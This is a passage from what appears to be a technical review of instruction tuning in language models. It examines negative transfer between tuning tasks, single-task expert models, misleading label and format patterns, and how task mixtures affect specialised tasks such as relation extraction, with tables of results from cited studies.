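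Siboni and Rostami wrote down their predictions for eight comparisons between a selected mixture and the full one before running them. Six showed clear gains of up to 14 points, and the other two showed small losses within the noise. This makes it unlikely that they picked lucky mixtures afterwards. But with a fixed budget, a mixture of four types also contains more examples of each than a mixture of seven, and no run separates the effect of the extra examples from that of the selection. The scoring is also indirect. A program counts a free-text answer as correct if its wording is close enough to a reference answer written by another model. When they compared only single-sentence answers, the two largest gains remained, but two others disappeared or reversed.

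### One task against hundreds

The smallest possible mixture is a single task. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Benefits of Training Expert Language Models over Instruction Tuning*, compared T0-3B, the smaller of the T0 models, with "expert" models that each learned just one task. All the models started from the same 3-billion-parameter T5 and had no preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between tuning on many tasks and tuning on one.

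They collected 36 of T0's training datasets, with 296 prompts in total, and trained one expert on each prompt. They counted each prompt as a task, so they describe T0-3B as having learned more than 300 tasks, although many of these are rewordings of the same task. For each expert, they froze the T5 weights and trained an adapter, a small added module with about 100 million parameters. They then tested each expert zero-shot on the 11 datasets that Sanh and colleagues had used to test T0.

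Seven of the 296 experts had a higher average than T0-3B. The best was trained on Cosmos QA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require common sense about everyday situations, and averaged 54.63 against T0-3B's 51.43. The table shows accuracy for this expert and for two ways of picking a different expert for each dataset, which the next subsection explains.

| Unseen dataset | T0-3B | Cosmos QA expert | Retrieved expert | Best expert for each dataset |
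|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (completion) | 75.1 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 92.9 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 27.2 | 43.8 | 34.6 | 55.0 |
| StoryCloze (completion) | 84.9 | 97.1 | 86.3 | 97.5 |
| RTE (entailment) | 60.6 | 49.5 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| CB (entailment) | 48.8 | 49.5 | 43.6 | 70.1 |
| ANLI, average of three sets (entailment) | 34.0 | 36.2 | 33.8 | 40.7 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.9 | 56.7 | 61.6 | 64.4 |
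| WSC (coreference) | 65.0 | 57.0 | 62.2 | 65.8 |
| WiC (word sense) | 51.3 | 49.0 | 53.0 | 58.9 |
| Average of all 11 | 51.4 | 54.6 | 53.5 | 63.4 |

The Cosmos QA expert's lead over T0-3B comes entirely from sentence completion, where it scores 12 to 17 points higher on each dataset. Across the other eight datasets, T0-3B scores one point higher on average. The expert trails T0-3B by 11 points on RTE, where it does no better than guessing, and by 8 on WSC.

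Completion is also the kind of test closest to the expert's training task, Cosmos QA. Wei and colleagues left Cosmos QA out of FLAN's training mixture when they tested on commonsense completion, because they considered the two too similar. By their rule, these three datasets were not fully unseen. But T0-3B had the same advantage, since it also trained on Cosmos QA, and it did much worse. T0's many other tasks seem to have diluted or disrupted something useful for completion, while supplying something useful for RTE and WSC.

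The training method may account for part of this lead, since training updated all of T0-3B's weights but only an adapter for each expert. Jang and colleagues also trained experts on whole datasets, updating all the weights. The one trained on Cosmos QA averaged 53.5, so most of the lead remained.

The way they chose the expert is a more serious problem. They ranked all 296 experts by average score on the 11 datasets, then reported the top expert's score on those same datasets. That score probably reflects luck as well as ability, so the expert's lead overstates how well it would do elsewhere. The fairest check is a set of 13 tasks from another benchmark, BIG-bench, which played no part in the choice. On those tasks, the same expert averaged 48.13 and T0-3B averaged 46.84, a lead of 1.29 points compared with 3.20 on the original 11 datasets. The expert beat T0-3B on only six of the 13 tasks,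 one of them by 0.04 points.

Luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because all seven successful experts were trained on multiple-choice datasets that require common sense. Four used Cosmos QA with different prompts, two used DREAM and one used Social IQA. The answer format also mattered. The four successful Cosmos QA experts were trained to answer with the text of the chosen option, and their averages were between 53.2 and 54.7. Four others were trained on the same dataset to answer with only the option's label, and their averages were between 48.2 and 50.5, all below T0-3B.

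No expert did well on every task. Jang and colleagues also tested the models on eight unseen tasks that require free-text answers, such as simplifying a passage or writing a haiku. The best expert on these tasks, which had been trained to summarise dialogues, averaged 44.8, compared with 38.0 for T0-3B. Three-quarters of that lead came from one task, imitating the style of tweets. On the 11 datasets in the table, the same expert averaged about nine points less than T0-3B.

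### Choosing an expert for each task

If different experts suit different tasks, a system could keep all of them and pick one for each new task. Jang and colleagues built such a system. For each expert, they stored 100 of its training examples as vectors, using an encoder that places similar texts close together. For a new task, the system takes 32 of the task's inputs, without their answers, and finds the nearest stored example for each. The expert with the most matches is then used for the whole task.

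This retrieval averaged 53.48 on the 11 datasets, two points above T0-3B, but 32.6 on the eight free-text tasks, five points below T0-3B. The higher average on the 11 datasets depends on choices that Jang and colleagues made after seeing the test scores. They tried 13 ready-made encoders, and only two averaged above T0-3B. With the best encoder, they also tried ten ways of writing out an example before encoding it, and the nine they rejected averaged between 43.8 and 49.5. Picking an expert at random averaged 43.7, so retrieval does better than random choice, but there is little evidence that it would beat T0-3B on a new set of tasks.

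The last column of the table shows the scores the system would get if it always picked the expert that scored highest on the test itself. The average is 63.37, higher than the 60.76 of the 11-billion-parameter T0. Jang and colleagues call this an upper bound because in real use nobody knows the test scores in advance.

Some of that 63.37 is also luck. The experts were ranked on 300 questions per dataset. If 296 models guessed independently on 300 two-choice questions, the best would be expected to get about 58 per cent right. The best expert scored 58.9 on WiC, which is also two-choice. The experts are not independent, and their scores average over several prompts, so the true inflation is probably smaller. It's still unwise to read the 12-point gap to T0-3B as the amount a better retriever could recover.

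### More examples of each task

The number of examples per task matters separately from the number of tasks, and more examples may well be worse. After Mueller and colleagues tuned T5-Large, it was better at in-context learning but harder to adapt with a little further training. It was still harder to adapt when its prompts included solved examples during that further training.

They then varied the maximum number of examples per task between 10 and 5,000. As the limit rose, the model got worse at unseen tasks both with solved examples in the prompt and after further training. Ten examples per task were enough for strong in-context learning. They attribute the decline to the model forgetting more of its general knowledge from pretraining as it trains on extra examples of the same tasks.

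Lowering the limit on examples per task also meant far less training overall, because the training set shrank from about 1.5 million examples at a limit of 5,000 to 6,190 at a limit of 10. It also changed the mix of tasks, which had equal shares of the data at the lowest limit, while large datasets had larger shares at higher limits. The reduced training is harder to rule out as an explanation for the benefit than the equal shares. Equal shares probably don't explain it, because in a separate comparison on the full data, sampling all tasks equally led to worse in-context learning than sampling them in proportion to their size.

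The scores during training suggest that tuning should not stop early. The model's ability to adapt through further training fell sharply in the first 50,000 steps, then partly recovered over the next 250,000. In-context learning improved throughout. Repeating a few tasks too often may therefore have different effects from training for too many steps on a broad mixture.

Mueller and colleagues also tested a remedy for forgetting. After every three steps of instruction tuning, they added one step on C4, the web text that the base model had learned from, while keeping the number of instruction-tuning steps the same. The resulting model was easier to adapt. It was also better at in-context learning, which is more surprising because C4 contains no task instructions and the base model had already trained on it. This result supports the forgetting explanation more strongly than the comparison of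 example limits does, because the instruction data did not change.

Other studies disagree about how general the damage is. Longpre and colleagues found that instruction tuning made T5 easier to train on new tasks. *CLASS-IT* (2025) studied very small models trained on a modest amount of text. Instruction tuning helped them somewhat after further training on the test task, but the benefit was less obvious zero-shot. Mueller and colleagues found the reverse, though *CLASS-IT*'s zero-shot tests mostly measured grammar and factual knowledge, not instruction following.

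Increasing the total amount of data can still help. In *Infinity Instruct* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model kept improving as the number of instruction examples grew, with large gains in mathematics. The study enlarged a broad collection rather than adding examples to a fixed set of tasks, and it did not restrict its tests to unseen tasks. Its result is compatible with the T5-Large result if the added examples introduced new kinds of problems.

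### Could task difficulty explain the correlation?

Mueller and colleagues argue that a model's ability to learn from further training on a few examples is closely connected to its ability to learn from examples in the prompt, so damage to one may hold back the other. For each unseen task, they measured the tuned model's loss after further training on five examples, and its loss when it saw solved examples only in the prompt. Their most striking evidence is that the two losses had a rank correlation of 0.936 across tasks.

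Difficulty alone could produce a number like that. Some tasks require a one-word answer from a short list and others a free-text sentence, so some will have a high loss whichever way the model learns them. Suppose that the loss on task $k$ is a shared difficulty $D_k$ plus a part that is specific to the method:

$$\text{loss after further training} = D_k + a_k, \qquad \text{loss in context} = D_k + b_k$$

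If $a_k$ and $b_k$ have nothing to do with each other or with the difficulty, and both have variance $\sigma^2$, the ordinary correlation between the two losses is

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(D)}{\mathrm{Var}(D) + \sigma^2}$$

This equals 0.936 when the variance of difficulty is about 15 times $\sigma^2$, so the standard deviation of task difficulty would have to be about four times that of how tasks respond to one method. That is quite plausible for a collection in which losses range from close to zero to 6 or more. The correlation would then be very high even if the two kinds of learning shared no mechanism.

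A better test compares changes in the two losses, because a fixed difficulty cancels out when the same task is measured twice. Mueller and colleagues report three such comparisons:

| Change between | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| A limit of 50 examples per task and a limit of 5,000 | 0.705 |
| The start of tuning and step 50,000 | 0.245 |
| Step 50,000 and step 300,000 | 0.621 |

The first row uses changes in loss, and the other two use changes in ROUGE-L. Two of the correlations are still substantial, so difficulty does not fully explain them. But some tasks may be more sensitive than others to any change in the model, which would make both measures move together without one causing the other.

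The lowest value, 0.245 for the first 50,000 steps, is the hardest to reconcile with the argument. The model loses most of its ability to adapt during those steps, so if that loss were limiting in-context learning, the tasks that suffered most should have gained least in context, but the relation is weak. The changes in the two abilities are related in later training, but the evidence that forgetting limits in-context learning comes mainly from the C4 experiment.

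### Interference between the tasks themselves

The drawbacks of a broad mixture are easiest to see on the tasks it contains. Jang and colleagues tested T0-3B on the datasets it had trained on, and compared it with experts that the retrieval system picked, each tuned on fewer tasks. The experts averaged 57.7 and T0-3B 47.3. The gap was widest in topic classification, at 96.5 against 60.0. These results show interference among trained tasks, but they don't show that a broad mixture hurts performance on unseen ones.

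Adding tasks may harm larger models less. In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues (2025) instruction-tuned base models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on school mathematics, summarisation and general instructions, either separately or together. The training data covered English and four other languages, and they increased the amount of non-English data from run to run. They measured mathematics performance as average accuracy across eight languages.

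At 7 billion parameters, the best run tuned on mathematics alone reached 41 per cent in mathematics, while the best run tuned on all three tasks reached 34. The mixed runs also varied widely, with averages between 12 and 34 per cent. Mixing did not lower scores on the other two tasks. At 35 billion parameters, the best mathematics average was 66 per cent with tuning on mathematics alone and 69 per cent with tuning on all three tasks.

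The mixed runs contained 5,000 English mathematics examples, half as many as the separate runs, so interference or the shortage of examples could explain the smaller model's lower score. But the shortage explains the large swings between neighbouring runs less well. The difference between the two model sizes also fits the T5 results of Longpre and colleagues, in which larger models lost less on trained tasks as the mixture grew.

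Larger models still showed the interference that Siboni and Rostami measured on unseen tasks. Training on critiques lowered accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9 to 12 points, compared with an average training type, in every Qwen3 model from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. One possible reason for the contrast, which neither study tested, is that a larger model can store several trained tasks side by side but must still select which learned behaviour to apply to a new one.

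For a specialised field, the best mixture may depend on whether the test tasks are new. *ArgInstruct* (2025) tuned the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 52,000 examples drawn from different combinations of three sources: tasks about analysing arguments, similar model-generated tasks, and general instructions. The model tuned only on the first source ranked best on new examples of those tasks, but the model tuned on all three ranked best on argumentation tasks absent from its training.

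How close the tuning tasks are to the test task probably matters too, but the evidence is limited. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compared four mixtures at different distances from an entailment task and found that closer ones gave better results, though the trend was not statistically significant. In half of Siboni and Rostami's comparisons, the task types most similar to the target included the one that harmed performance on it most, so they found similarity alone to be an unreliable guide.

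Similar trade-offs occur in reinforcement learning. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model given reinforcement learning on mathematics alone with one given it on several subjects. Both were tested on 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 64 attempts at each problem. The model trained on several subjects had a higher average score, doing better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. This is evidence about reinforcement learning, not instruction tuning, but it illustrates how average performance can improve while performance on many individual problems gets worse.

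### Tests that developers did not use

Developers of an instruction-tuned model usually try many mixtures and keep the one with the best scores. If they report those same scores, the winning mixture looks better than it would on new tasks, which is the same problem as with the Cosmos QA expert. They can guard against this by setting some tests aside until all the choices are final. Ettinger and colleagues did this for the Olmo 3 base model, which they did not run on their held-out benchmarks before release.

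A test created after the model's release gives even stronger protection. *How2Everything* (2026) introduced one in which models write step-by-step procedures, and applied it to OLMo 2, an earlier model family from the same institute. The table shows scores after each of three successive training stages.

| Model | After pretraining | After midtraining | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 1.59 | 6.39 | 5.96 |
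| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 10.43 | 22.29 | 27.36 |

Post-training raised the larger model's score five points above that of its midtrained base and left the smaller model's almost unchanged. These figures cover all of post-training, so they don't isolate the effect of instruction tuning or of the number of tasks in it. Midtraining raised both models' scores more than post-training did.

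## What misleading patterns can a model pick up from tuning tasks?

Siboni and Rostami found that training on critiques made models worse at multi-hop questions, even though both kinds of example came from the same research papers. One proposed explanation for losses like this is that a model learns habits during tuning that are wrong for the new task.

The misleading-pattern hypothesis is that tuning teaches a model patterns that hold across the task mixture, and that the model then applies them to a task where they are false. These patterns include the form and length of answers, which labels are likely, and what a label word usually means. Training doesn't discourage relying on these patterns as long as they give the right answers on the tuning tasks, because a model that relies on them then has the same loss as one that follows the instruction.

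Task mixtures often include sentiment datasets, which label approving text "positive". A model tuned on them may misapply that label when a hospital uses it to sort laboratory reports into "positive" (the test found the disease) and "negative" (it did not). For example, it may label the report "No malignant cells seen. Excellent result." as "positive", when the correct label is "negative". Label frequencies could also mislead the model. Some sentiment datasets contain equal numbers of positive and negative texts, whereas perhaps one laboratory report in twenty is positive. A model that used the two labels equally often would get at least 45 of every 100 reports wrong.

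A base model might make the same mistakes, since web text also links "positive" with good news. Testing the hypothesis therefore requires comparing the tuned model with the base model or, better, with a model tuned on similar data without the pattern. Finding a matching pattern in the tuning data after seeing an error is weaker evidence, because a large mixture contains something that resembles almost any error. The hypothesis might also explain poor scores on relation extraction (identifying how two things named in a text are related) and overconfident answers on tasks with many valid outputs.

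### Learning the answer format

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested how much of an instruction a model needs during tuning. They tuned a T5 with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, without preference tuning or reinforcement learning, and tested it on the collection's 119 unseen tasks. In some runs they reduced the task definitions to a list of possible labels for classification tasks and removed them entirely for other tasks. In other runs they used false examples, whose answers had the right form but were wrong.

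Tuning on stripped definitions worked almost as well as tuning on the originals. False examples also did little harm with 50 or fewer training examples per task, but true examples worked slightly better with 200 or more.

Definitions may still matter. In the experiment on definitions, every prompt also contained two solved examples, which could have shown the model what the task was and made the definition redundant. In FLAN's zero-shot tests, where prompts had no solved examples, a model tuned without instructions did no better on average than the base model.

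Kung and Peng also measured how well random guessing among the valid labels would do on the classification tasks. The table compares this baseline with several models. The last column gives scores when the researchers restricted the model to valid labels.

| Model | Answers that are valid labels (%) | Correct (%) | Correct, valid labels only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned T5 | 27 | 12.8 | not reported |
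| T5 tuned on 1 example per task | 97 | 43 | not reported |
| T5 tuned on 10 examples per task | 96.2 | 44.3 | 47.1 |
| T0 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 51.3 |
| Random guessing | 100 | 42.6 | 42.6 |

One example per task raised accuracy by 30 points, to about the level of guessing. Since an answer can be correct only if it is a valid label, accuracy is a product of two parts:

$$P(\text{correct}) = P(\text{valid}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{valid})$$

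Dividing the third column by the second gives the share of valid labels that were correct, which was about 47 per cent for the untuned model and about 44 per cent for the model tuned on one example per task. Tuning made valid labels far more common but no more accurate. This calculation is rough, because the untuned model may have given valid labels mainly on easier tasks, but it supports Kung and Peng's view that most of the early gain came from learning the format.

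Models learned more than that from tuning when they were larger or had more data. The same T5 reached 52 per cent with 200 examples per task. LLaMA, a base model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 4 per cent to 59 per cent when tuned on the original definitions and to 57 per cent when tuned on stripped ones, both well above guessing.

Learning the format helped in these cases because the unseen tasks required answers in a similar format, so none of this is negative transfer. T0 comes closer to showing harm from a learned format. It had scored poorly on Super-NaturalInstructions, and over a third of its answers to classification tasks were not valid labels. Once Kung and Peng restricted its output, it beat their tuned T5 on these tasks. T0's invalid answers had hidden part of its ability, but only a test of its base model under the same restriction could show whether tuning had made it worse.

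### Unfamiliar wording

If a model learns to recognise particular instructions, rewording them should lower its score. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write new instructions for tasks from MMLU and BIG-bench. The paper compares these with general instructions from each model's tuning data, such as a request to pick the correct option. The models had supervised tuning only, and included Alpaca, a version of LLaMA tuned on 52,000 examples written by another model, and T0++, a version of T0 tuned on more datasets.

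| Model | Accuracy with familiar instructions | Accuracy with new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 57.3 | 54.2 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 |

Sun and colleagues describe the average loss as over five points, but the losses in the table average 3.8. The losses also vary widely by task. On classification with more than two classes, the smaller Alpaca's score fell from 32.1 to 16.4, while on MMLU the scores of four of the five models changed by less than a point. Larger models were not clearly more robust, since the gap for Flan-T5 did not shrink between 80 million and 11 billion parameters.

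The new instructions may have been less clear than the published ones, but a second experiment makes this less likely to be the full explanation. On seven BIG-bench datasets, Sun and colleagues gave the larger Flan-T5 a familiar instruction for a different task that required the same form of answer. On average, the model did better with this wrong instruction than with a correct but new one. As in Kung and Peng's experiment, information about the form of the answer seems to have mattered more than the description of the task.

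This is a practical problem for specialised tasks, because their instructions will often be unlike any in the tuning mixture. However, Sun and colleagues compared each tuned model only with itself. A base model can also be sensitive to wording, so their results don't show that tuning caused the sensitivity or that the tuned models performed worse than their base models.

### Borrowed phrases and answer length

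A model can also pick up particular phrases from its tuning examples. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) instruction-tuned several base models, including LLaMA-2, and asked experts to mark false or useless phrases in the answers. One model, tuned on Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written examples, gave "Hooptown U.S.A." as the longest word in English and "atom" as the shortest. Dolly contains an example about Spokane, which has that nickname and hosts the world's largest basketball tournament, and another that mentions the smallest atom.

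The experts then looked for tuning examples that might have supplied the wrong phrases. When training had updated all the weights, they traced 87 per cent of 1,000 such phrases to the tuning data, usually to examples about a similar concept. They traced only 13.9 per cent of 500 phrases for models tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Updating all the weights also changed the base model's word probabilities much more than LoRA did, which fits the idea that the fully tuned model absorbed more of the tuning text.

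Even so, this explanation came after the fact. The raters already knew the wrong phrase and were looking for a source, and people can find loose links between many pairs of texts. The large difference between the two training methods is harder to explain this way, unless the raters searched harder in one case. A direct test would be to delete the example about Spokane, tune the model again and ask the same question.

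Ghosh and colleagues tested the effect of answer length by changing the tuning data. They used LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples, many with long, expert answers from online forums. They had GPT-4 shorten the answers, tuned LLaMA-2 separately on the original and shortened versions, and asked four experts to compare the results. In 32.5 per cent of cases, only the model tuned on long answers produced a response extended with invented facts. In a further 18 per cent, only that model got the central facts wrong.

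This is better evidence that tuning on long answers can lead a model to write beyond its knowledge. But the shortened answers also differed in wording and content, and the experts' five categories didn't cover cases where only the model tuned on short answers was wrong. The study therefore can't show the net benefit of shorter answers. It also compares two tuned models, so it doesn't show that either was less accurate than the base model.

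### The usual meaning of a label

Experiments with flipped labels are more like the hospital example. The prompt contains solved examples with the labels swapped, for example with every favourable review labelled "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model has to ignore the usual meaning of these words to continue the pattern.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, gave this test to PaLM and Flan-PaLM, which differ only in instruction tuning on a task mixture. With 16 examples per class, and averaged over six tasks, the best PaLM base model followed the flipped labels 69 per cent of the time. No Flan-PaLM model did better than guessing. This is negative transfer relative to the base model, and neither preference tuning nor reinforcement learning can have caused it.

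Tuning had not made the models worse at learning from examples in general. When the researchers replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM, by 9.6 points at 8 billion parameters. Jerry Wei and colleagues conclude that tuning strengthened the models' ability to learn a mapping from examples, but strengthened their reliance on what labels usually mean even more.

A simple model shows how both results can hold at once. Let $m$ measure how strongly the everyday meaning of the labels favours "positive" for a given text, and let $e$ measure how strongly the examples in the prompt favour it. The weights $a$ and $b$ determine how much each counts:

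$$\log \frac{p(\text{positive})}{p(\text{negative})} = a\,m + b\,e$$

In ordinary tuning data, $m$ and $e$ have the same sign, so raising either weight lowers the loss. When the labels are "foo" and "bar", $m$ is zero and only $b$ affects the prediction. When the labels are flipped, $m$ and $e$ have opposite signs, and the product with the larger magnitude determines the prediction.

Suppose tuning raises $a$ from 1 to 3 and $b$ from 1.5 to 2. If $m = 0$ and $e = 1$, the probability of the answer that the examples support rises from 82 to 88 per cent. If $m = 1$ and $e = -1$, that probability falls from 62 to 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the directions of change match the results for PaLM and Flan-PaLM.

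Under this model, one possible remedy is to remove the meaning from the labels during training, so that only a larger $b$ can lower the loss. Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023) did this with 22 classification datasets in *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models*. They removed the instructions, replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, words or strings of letters, and trained Flan-PaLM further on prompts with solved examples. On new tasks with flipped labels, accuracy rose by 26.5 points at 8 billion parameters, 33.7 at 62 billion and 34.0 at 540 billion, although symbol tuning had included no flipped labels.

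This experiment changed the training data and measured the result, so it shows more directly than an error analysis that tuning can alter how much a model relies on the meaning of labels. It does not identify which datasets in Flan-PaLM's original mixture caused that reliance. Symbol tuning was also only a partial remedy, because the tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as the base models or better, but on average no better than guessing. The prompts contained only four examples per class, compared with 16 in the earlier study, which may be why even the base models did poorly. The smallest model also got worse at ordinary tasks with normal labels and instructions. Its accuracy fell from 63.9 to 57.6 per cent, evidently because relying on the usual meaning of labels had helped on those tasks.

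Later studies put the reversal into the instruction itself. In *Instruction-following Evaluation through Verbalizer Manipulation* (2023), even ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were also trained with reinforcement learning, did about as well as guessing when the instruction swapped the label names. Larger recent models do far better. In *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told post-trained Qwen3.5 models to classify a text and then give the opposite sentiment. On film reviews that a model had classified correctly under a normal instruction, it still gave the true sentiment 94 per cent of the time at 0.8 billion parameters, 50 per cent at 9 billion and 9 per cent at 27 billion.

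Wording still mattered in the middle of that range. On financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the request 57 per cent of the time on average, but the standard deviation across three phrasings was 47 points, so it must have followed at least one phrasing nearly always and ignored another nearly always.

Farajidizaji and Raina switched off the models' reasoning mode and took whichever label had the higher probability as the first word of the answer. A small model therefore had to find the true sentiment and reverse it in a single step, which it may have been unable to do. The experiments included no base models, so the failures could also come from pretraining. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* would support this explanation. It reports that the scores of 90 instruction-tuned models on different tasks correlated with the few-shot scores of their base models, and infers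 that pretraining limits what both kinds of model can do.

### Facts in the prompt

The same conflict arises between facts in the prompt and what a model learned in training. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) gave base and tuned models from three families prompts containing false claims. The tuned models rejected these claims much more often than the base models when the prompt stated them tersely, but at nearly the same rate when a coherent passage supported them. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) also found that base models generally followed contradictory context at least as much as tuned models did, with Qwen3-8B as an exception. Both studies used released models, which have usually had other post-training besides instruction tuning.

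A model is often right to reject a false statement. But sometimes the user means the statement to hold for the task, as when a laboratory defines its own scale or a puzzle has unusual rules. A model that has learned to trust its own knowledge over brief statements may then ignore information it needs.

The tuning data may be one cause. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction-tuning datasets and found few examples whose answers depended on a text supplied by the user. A model could therefore reach low training loss on most examples by using what it already knew. When the researchers added a special marker to the context-dependent examples during tuning, the model did better on similar tasks if the prompt included the marker. This supports their explanation by showing that a model can learn when to use context, but it doesn't show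 that the shortage of such examples caused the original decline in context-awareness.

Correcting the imbalance can create another. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), researchers further trained Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA tuned on users' conversations with ChatGPT, on context-dependent datasets. Its answers became more faithful to the supplied text, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9 per cent. The model had also learned from the new data to write much shorter answers, but this doesn't fully explain the drop, because a considerable drop remained among answers of similar length.

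### Changing one tuning task at a time

Researchers can check whether an unrelated task does damage by tuning a base model on that task alone and testing it on others. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) did this with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model, using LoRA and 10,000 examples from one dataset at a time. The table shows accuracy on Flipkart product reviews, labelled positive, negative or neutral, and on IMDB film reviews, labelled positive or negative.

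| Tuned on | Flipkart | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 63.6 | 51.5 |
| Paraphrase (PAWS) | 12.1 | 46.8 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 5.9 | 53.5 |
| Mathematics (MetaMath) | 46.1 | 49.7 |
| Toxic language | 83.9 | 51.0 |
| Amazon reviews, one to five stars | 40.0 | 69.1 |
| IMDB | 85.6 | 91.5 |
| Flipkart | 92.7 | 77.2 |

The losses on Flipkart after tuning on paraphrase and entailment are among the largest cases of negative transfer from a single unrelated task. They can't be due to chance, because the test had 2,000 questions. The losses did not carry over to IMDB in the same way, so tuning had not simply destroyed the model's ability to recognise sentiment.

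The model tuned on MNLI may have answered "neutral", one of MNLI's three labels, to nearly every Flipkart review. About 5 per cent of the reviews are neutral, so this would score about 5 per cent, close to the 5.9 in the table. The score alone can't confirm that the model carried the label over from MNLI. About 81 per cent of the reviews are positive, so a program that always answered "positive" would score 81 per cent. Tuning on toxic language may therefore have raised the score to 83.9 without teaching the model much about reviews.

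Krishna and colleagues also raised the share of negative reviews in the Flipkart tuning data to half and tuned the model again. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 77.2 to 57.8, even though IMDB has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. This shows that the balance of labels in one dataset can strongly affect accuracy on another.

Krishna and colleagues' explanation for the fall is more speculative. They suggest that the retrained model had learned to treat length as a sign of a negative review, since negative Flipkart reviews tend to be longer than positive ones and the model called too many IMDB reviews negative. Matching the lengths of positive and negative reviews before tuning could test this.

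Siboni and Rostami's experiments resemble real instruction tuning more closely because they varied the task types within a mixture, although they started from post-trained models. Critiques hurt performance on multi-hop questions about as much in the Mistral model as in Qwen3-32B, and multi-hop questions were the most damaging type for critiques in both models. In a second set of texts, abstracts about cancer immunotherapy, critiques were again the most harmful type for multi-hop questions.

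Such consistency suggests that something in the data, rather than a quirk of one model, causes the interference. That something may be a misleading pattern, but Siboni and Rostami don't settle on a cause. Differences in answer length are unlikely to be the main reason, because the amount of answer text in each training type did not account for the effects, and the two largest gains from better mixtures persisted in a comparison of only single-sentence answers. Differences in content remain a possible cause, because the passages behind the task types overlapped only partly. When a mixture included a harmful type, training on exactly the same examples in a different order also changed the score on the unseen task, which a list of the patterns in the data could not have predicted.

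## What happens when a specialised field is nearly absent from the tuning tasks?

General task mixtures contain many question-answering tasks but very few in law, medicine or information extraction. Under the rarity explanation, a tuned model does badly on a specialised task because its mixture contained few similar tasks.

A field's near absence from the tuning tasks, by itself, explains a small gain better than it explains a loss. If nothing in the mixture resembles a task, tuning may fail to help and leave the model about as good as its base model, which is weak transfer. Negative transfer requires something in the training to make the model worse at the task. Many studies of specialised fields compare a tuned model only with a smaller model trained for the task, so they can't show whether tuning caused a small gain or a loss.

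### Relation extraction in two formats

Relation extraction means identifying how two entities in a sentence are related, for example that a person lives in a particular city. In *Aligning Instruction Tasks Unlocks Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Relation Extractors*, Zhang, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2023) counted how often it occurs in public task mixtures. The mixtures used to train T0 and FLAN had no relation extraction tasks. In Super-NaturalInstructions, the largest mixture they examined, relation extraction made up less than 0.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with more than 12 per cent for question answering.

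They suspected that tuned models could do relation extraction but had been trained on too few examples in its usual format. If so, rewriting the task as multiple-choice question answering should help. The table shows an invented sentence in both formats, with fewer relations than a real prompt would list.

| Part of the prompt | Plain format | Question format |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Classify the relationship between the two entities | Choose the option that follows from the sentence |
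| Sentence | Ines Duarte moved to Porto in 2009 and still runs a bakery there. | The same |
| Entities | Entity 1: Ines Duarte. Entity 2: Porto | Already in the options |
| Possible answers | per:city_of_birth; per:city_of_death; per:cities_of_residence; no_relation | A. Ines Duarte was born in the city Porto. B. Ines Duarte died in the city Porto. C. Ines Duarte lives in the city Porto. D. Ines Duarte has no known relations to Porto. |
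| Correct answer | per:cities_of_residence | C |

Both prompts list the possible relations and leave out those that could not apply to the entities, such as the location of a person's headquarters. The question format turns each relation into a sentence with the names filled in, and the model answers with a single letter instead of a technical label.

Zhang and colleagues tested the two formats zero-shot on 1,000 sentences from each of four datasets. Three of the four are versions of one collection, TACRED, so the average depends heavily on that collection. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of the model's proposed relations that are correct, and recall $R$, the share of the relations in the data that the model finds:

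$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table gives average F1 as a percentage. The training column's entries for the OpenAI models come from a Chinese copy of OpenAI's model index on cfanz.cn.

| Model | Training after pretraining | Plain | Question | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL, 3 billion | Instruction tuning | 46.6 | 54.3 | +7.7 |
| Flan-T5-XXL, 11 billion | Instruction tuning | 46.5 | 55.1 | +8.6 |
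| code-davinci-002 | None (base model) | 39.8 | 43.9 | +4.1 |
| text-davinci-001 | Supervised tuning | 22.3 | 14.9 | −7.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised tuning | 43.2 | 45.9 | +2.7 |
| text-davinci-003 | Reinforcement learning from human preferences | 47.6 | 55.8 | +8.2 |

In the plain format, all of these models scored below DeBERTa, a much smaller model with 900 million parameters and training in textual entailment. DeBERTa averaged 50.1 by judging whether the sentence implied each possible relation. With the question format, both Flan-T5 models and text-davinci-003 scored higher than DeBERTa. The question format also raised the scores of smaller versions of Flan-T5, down to 80 million parameters, by between four and seven points.

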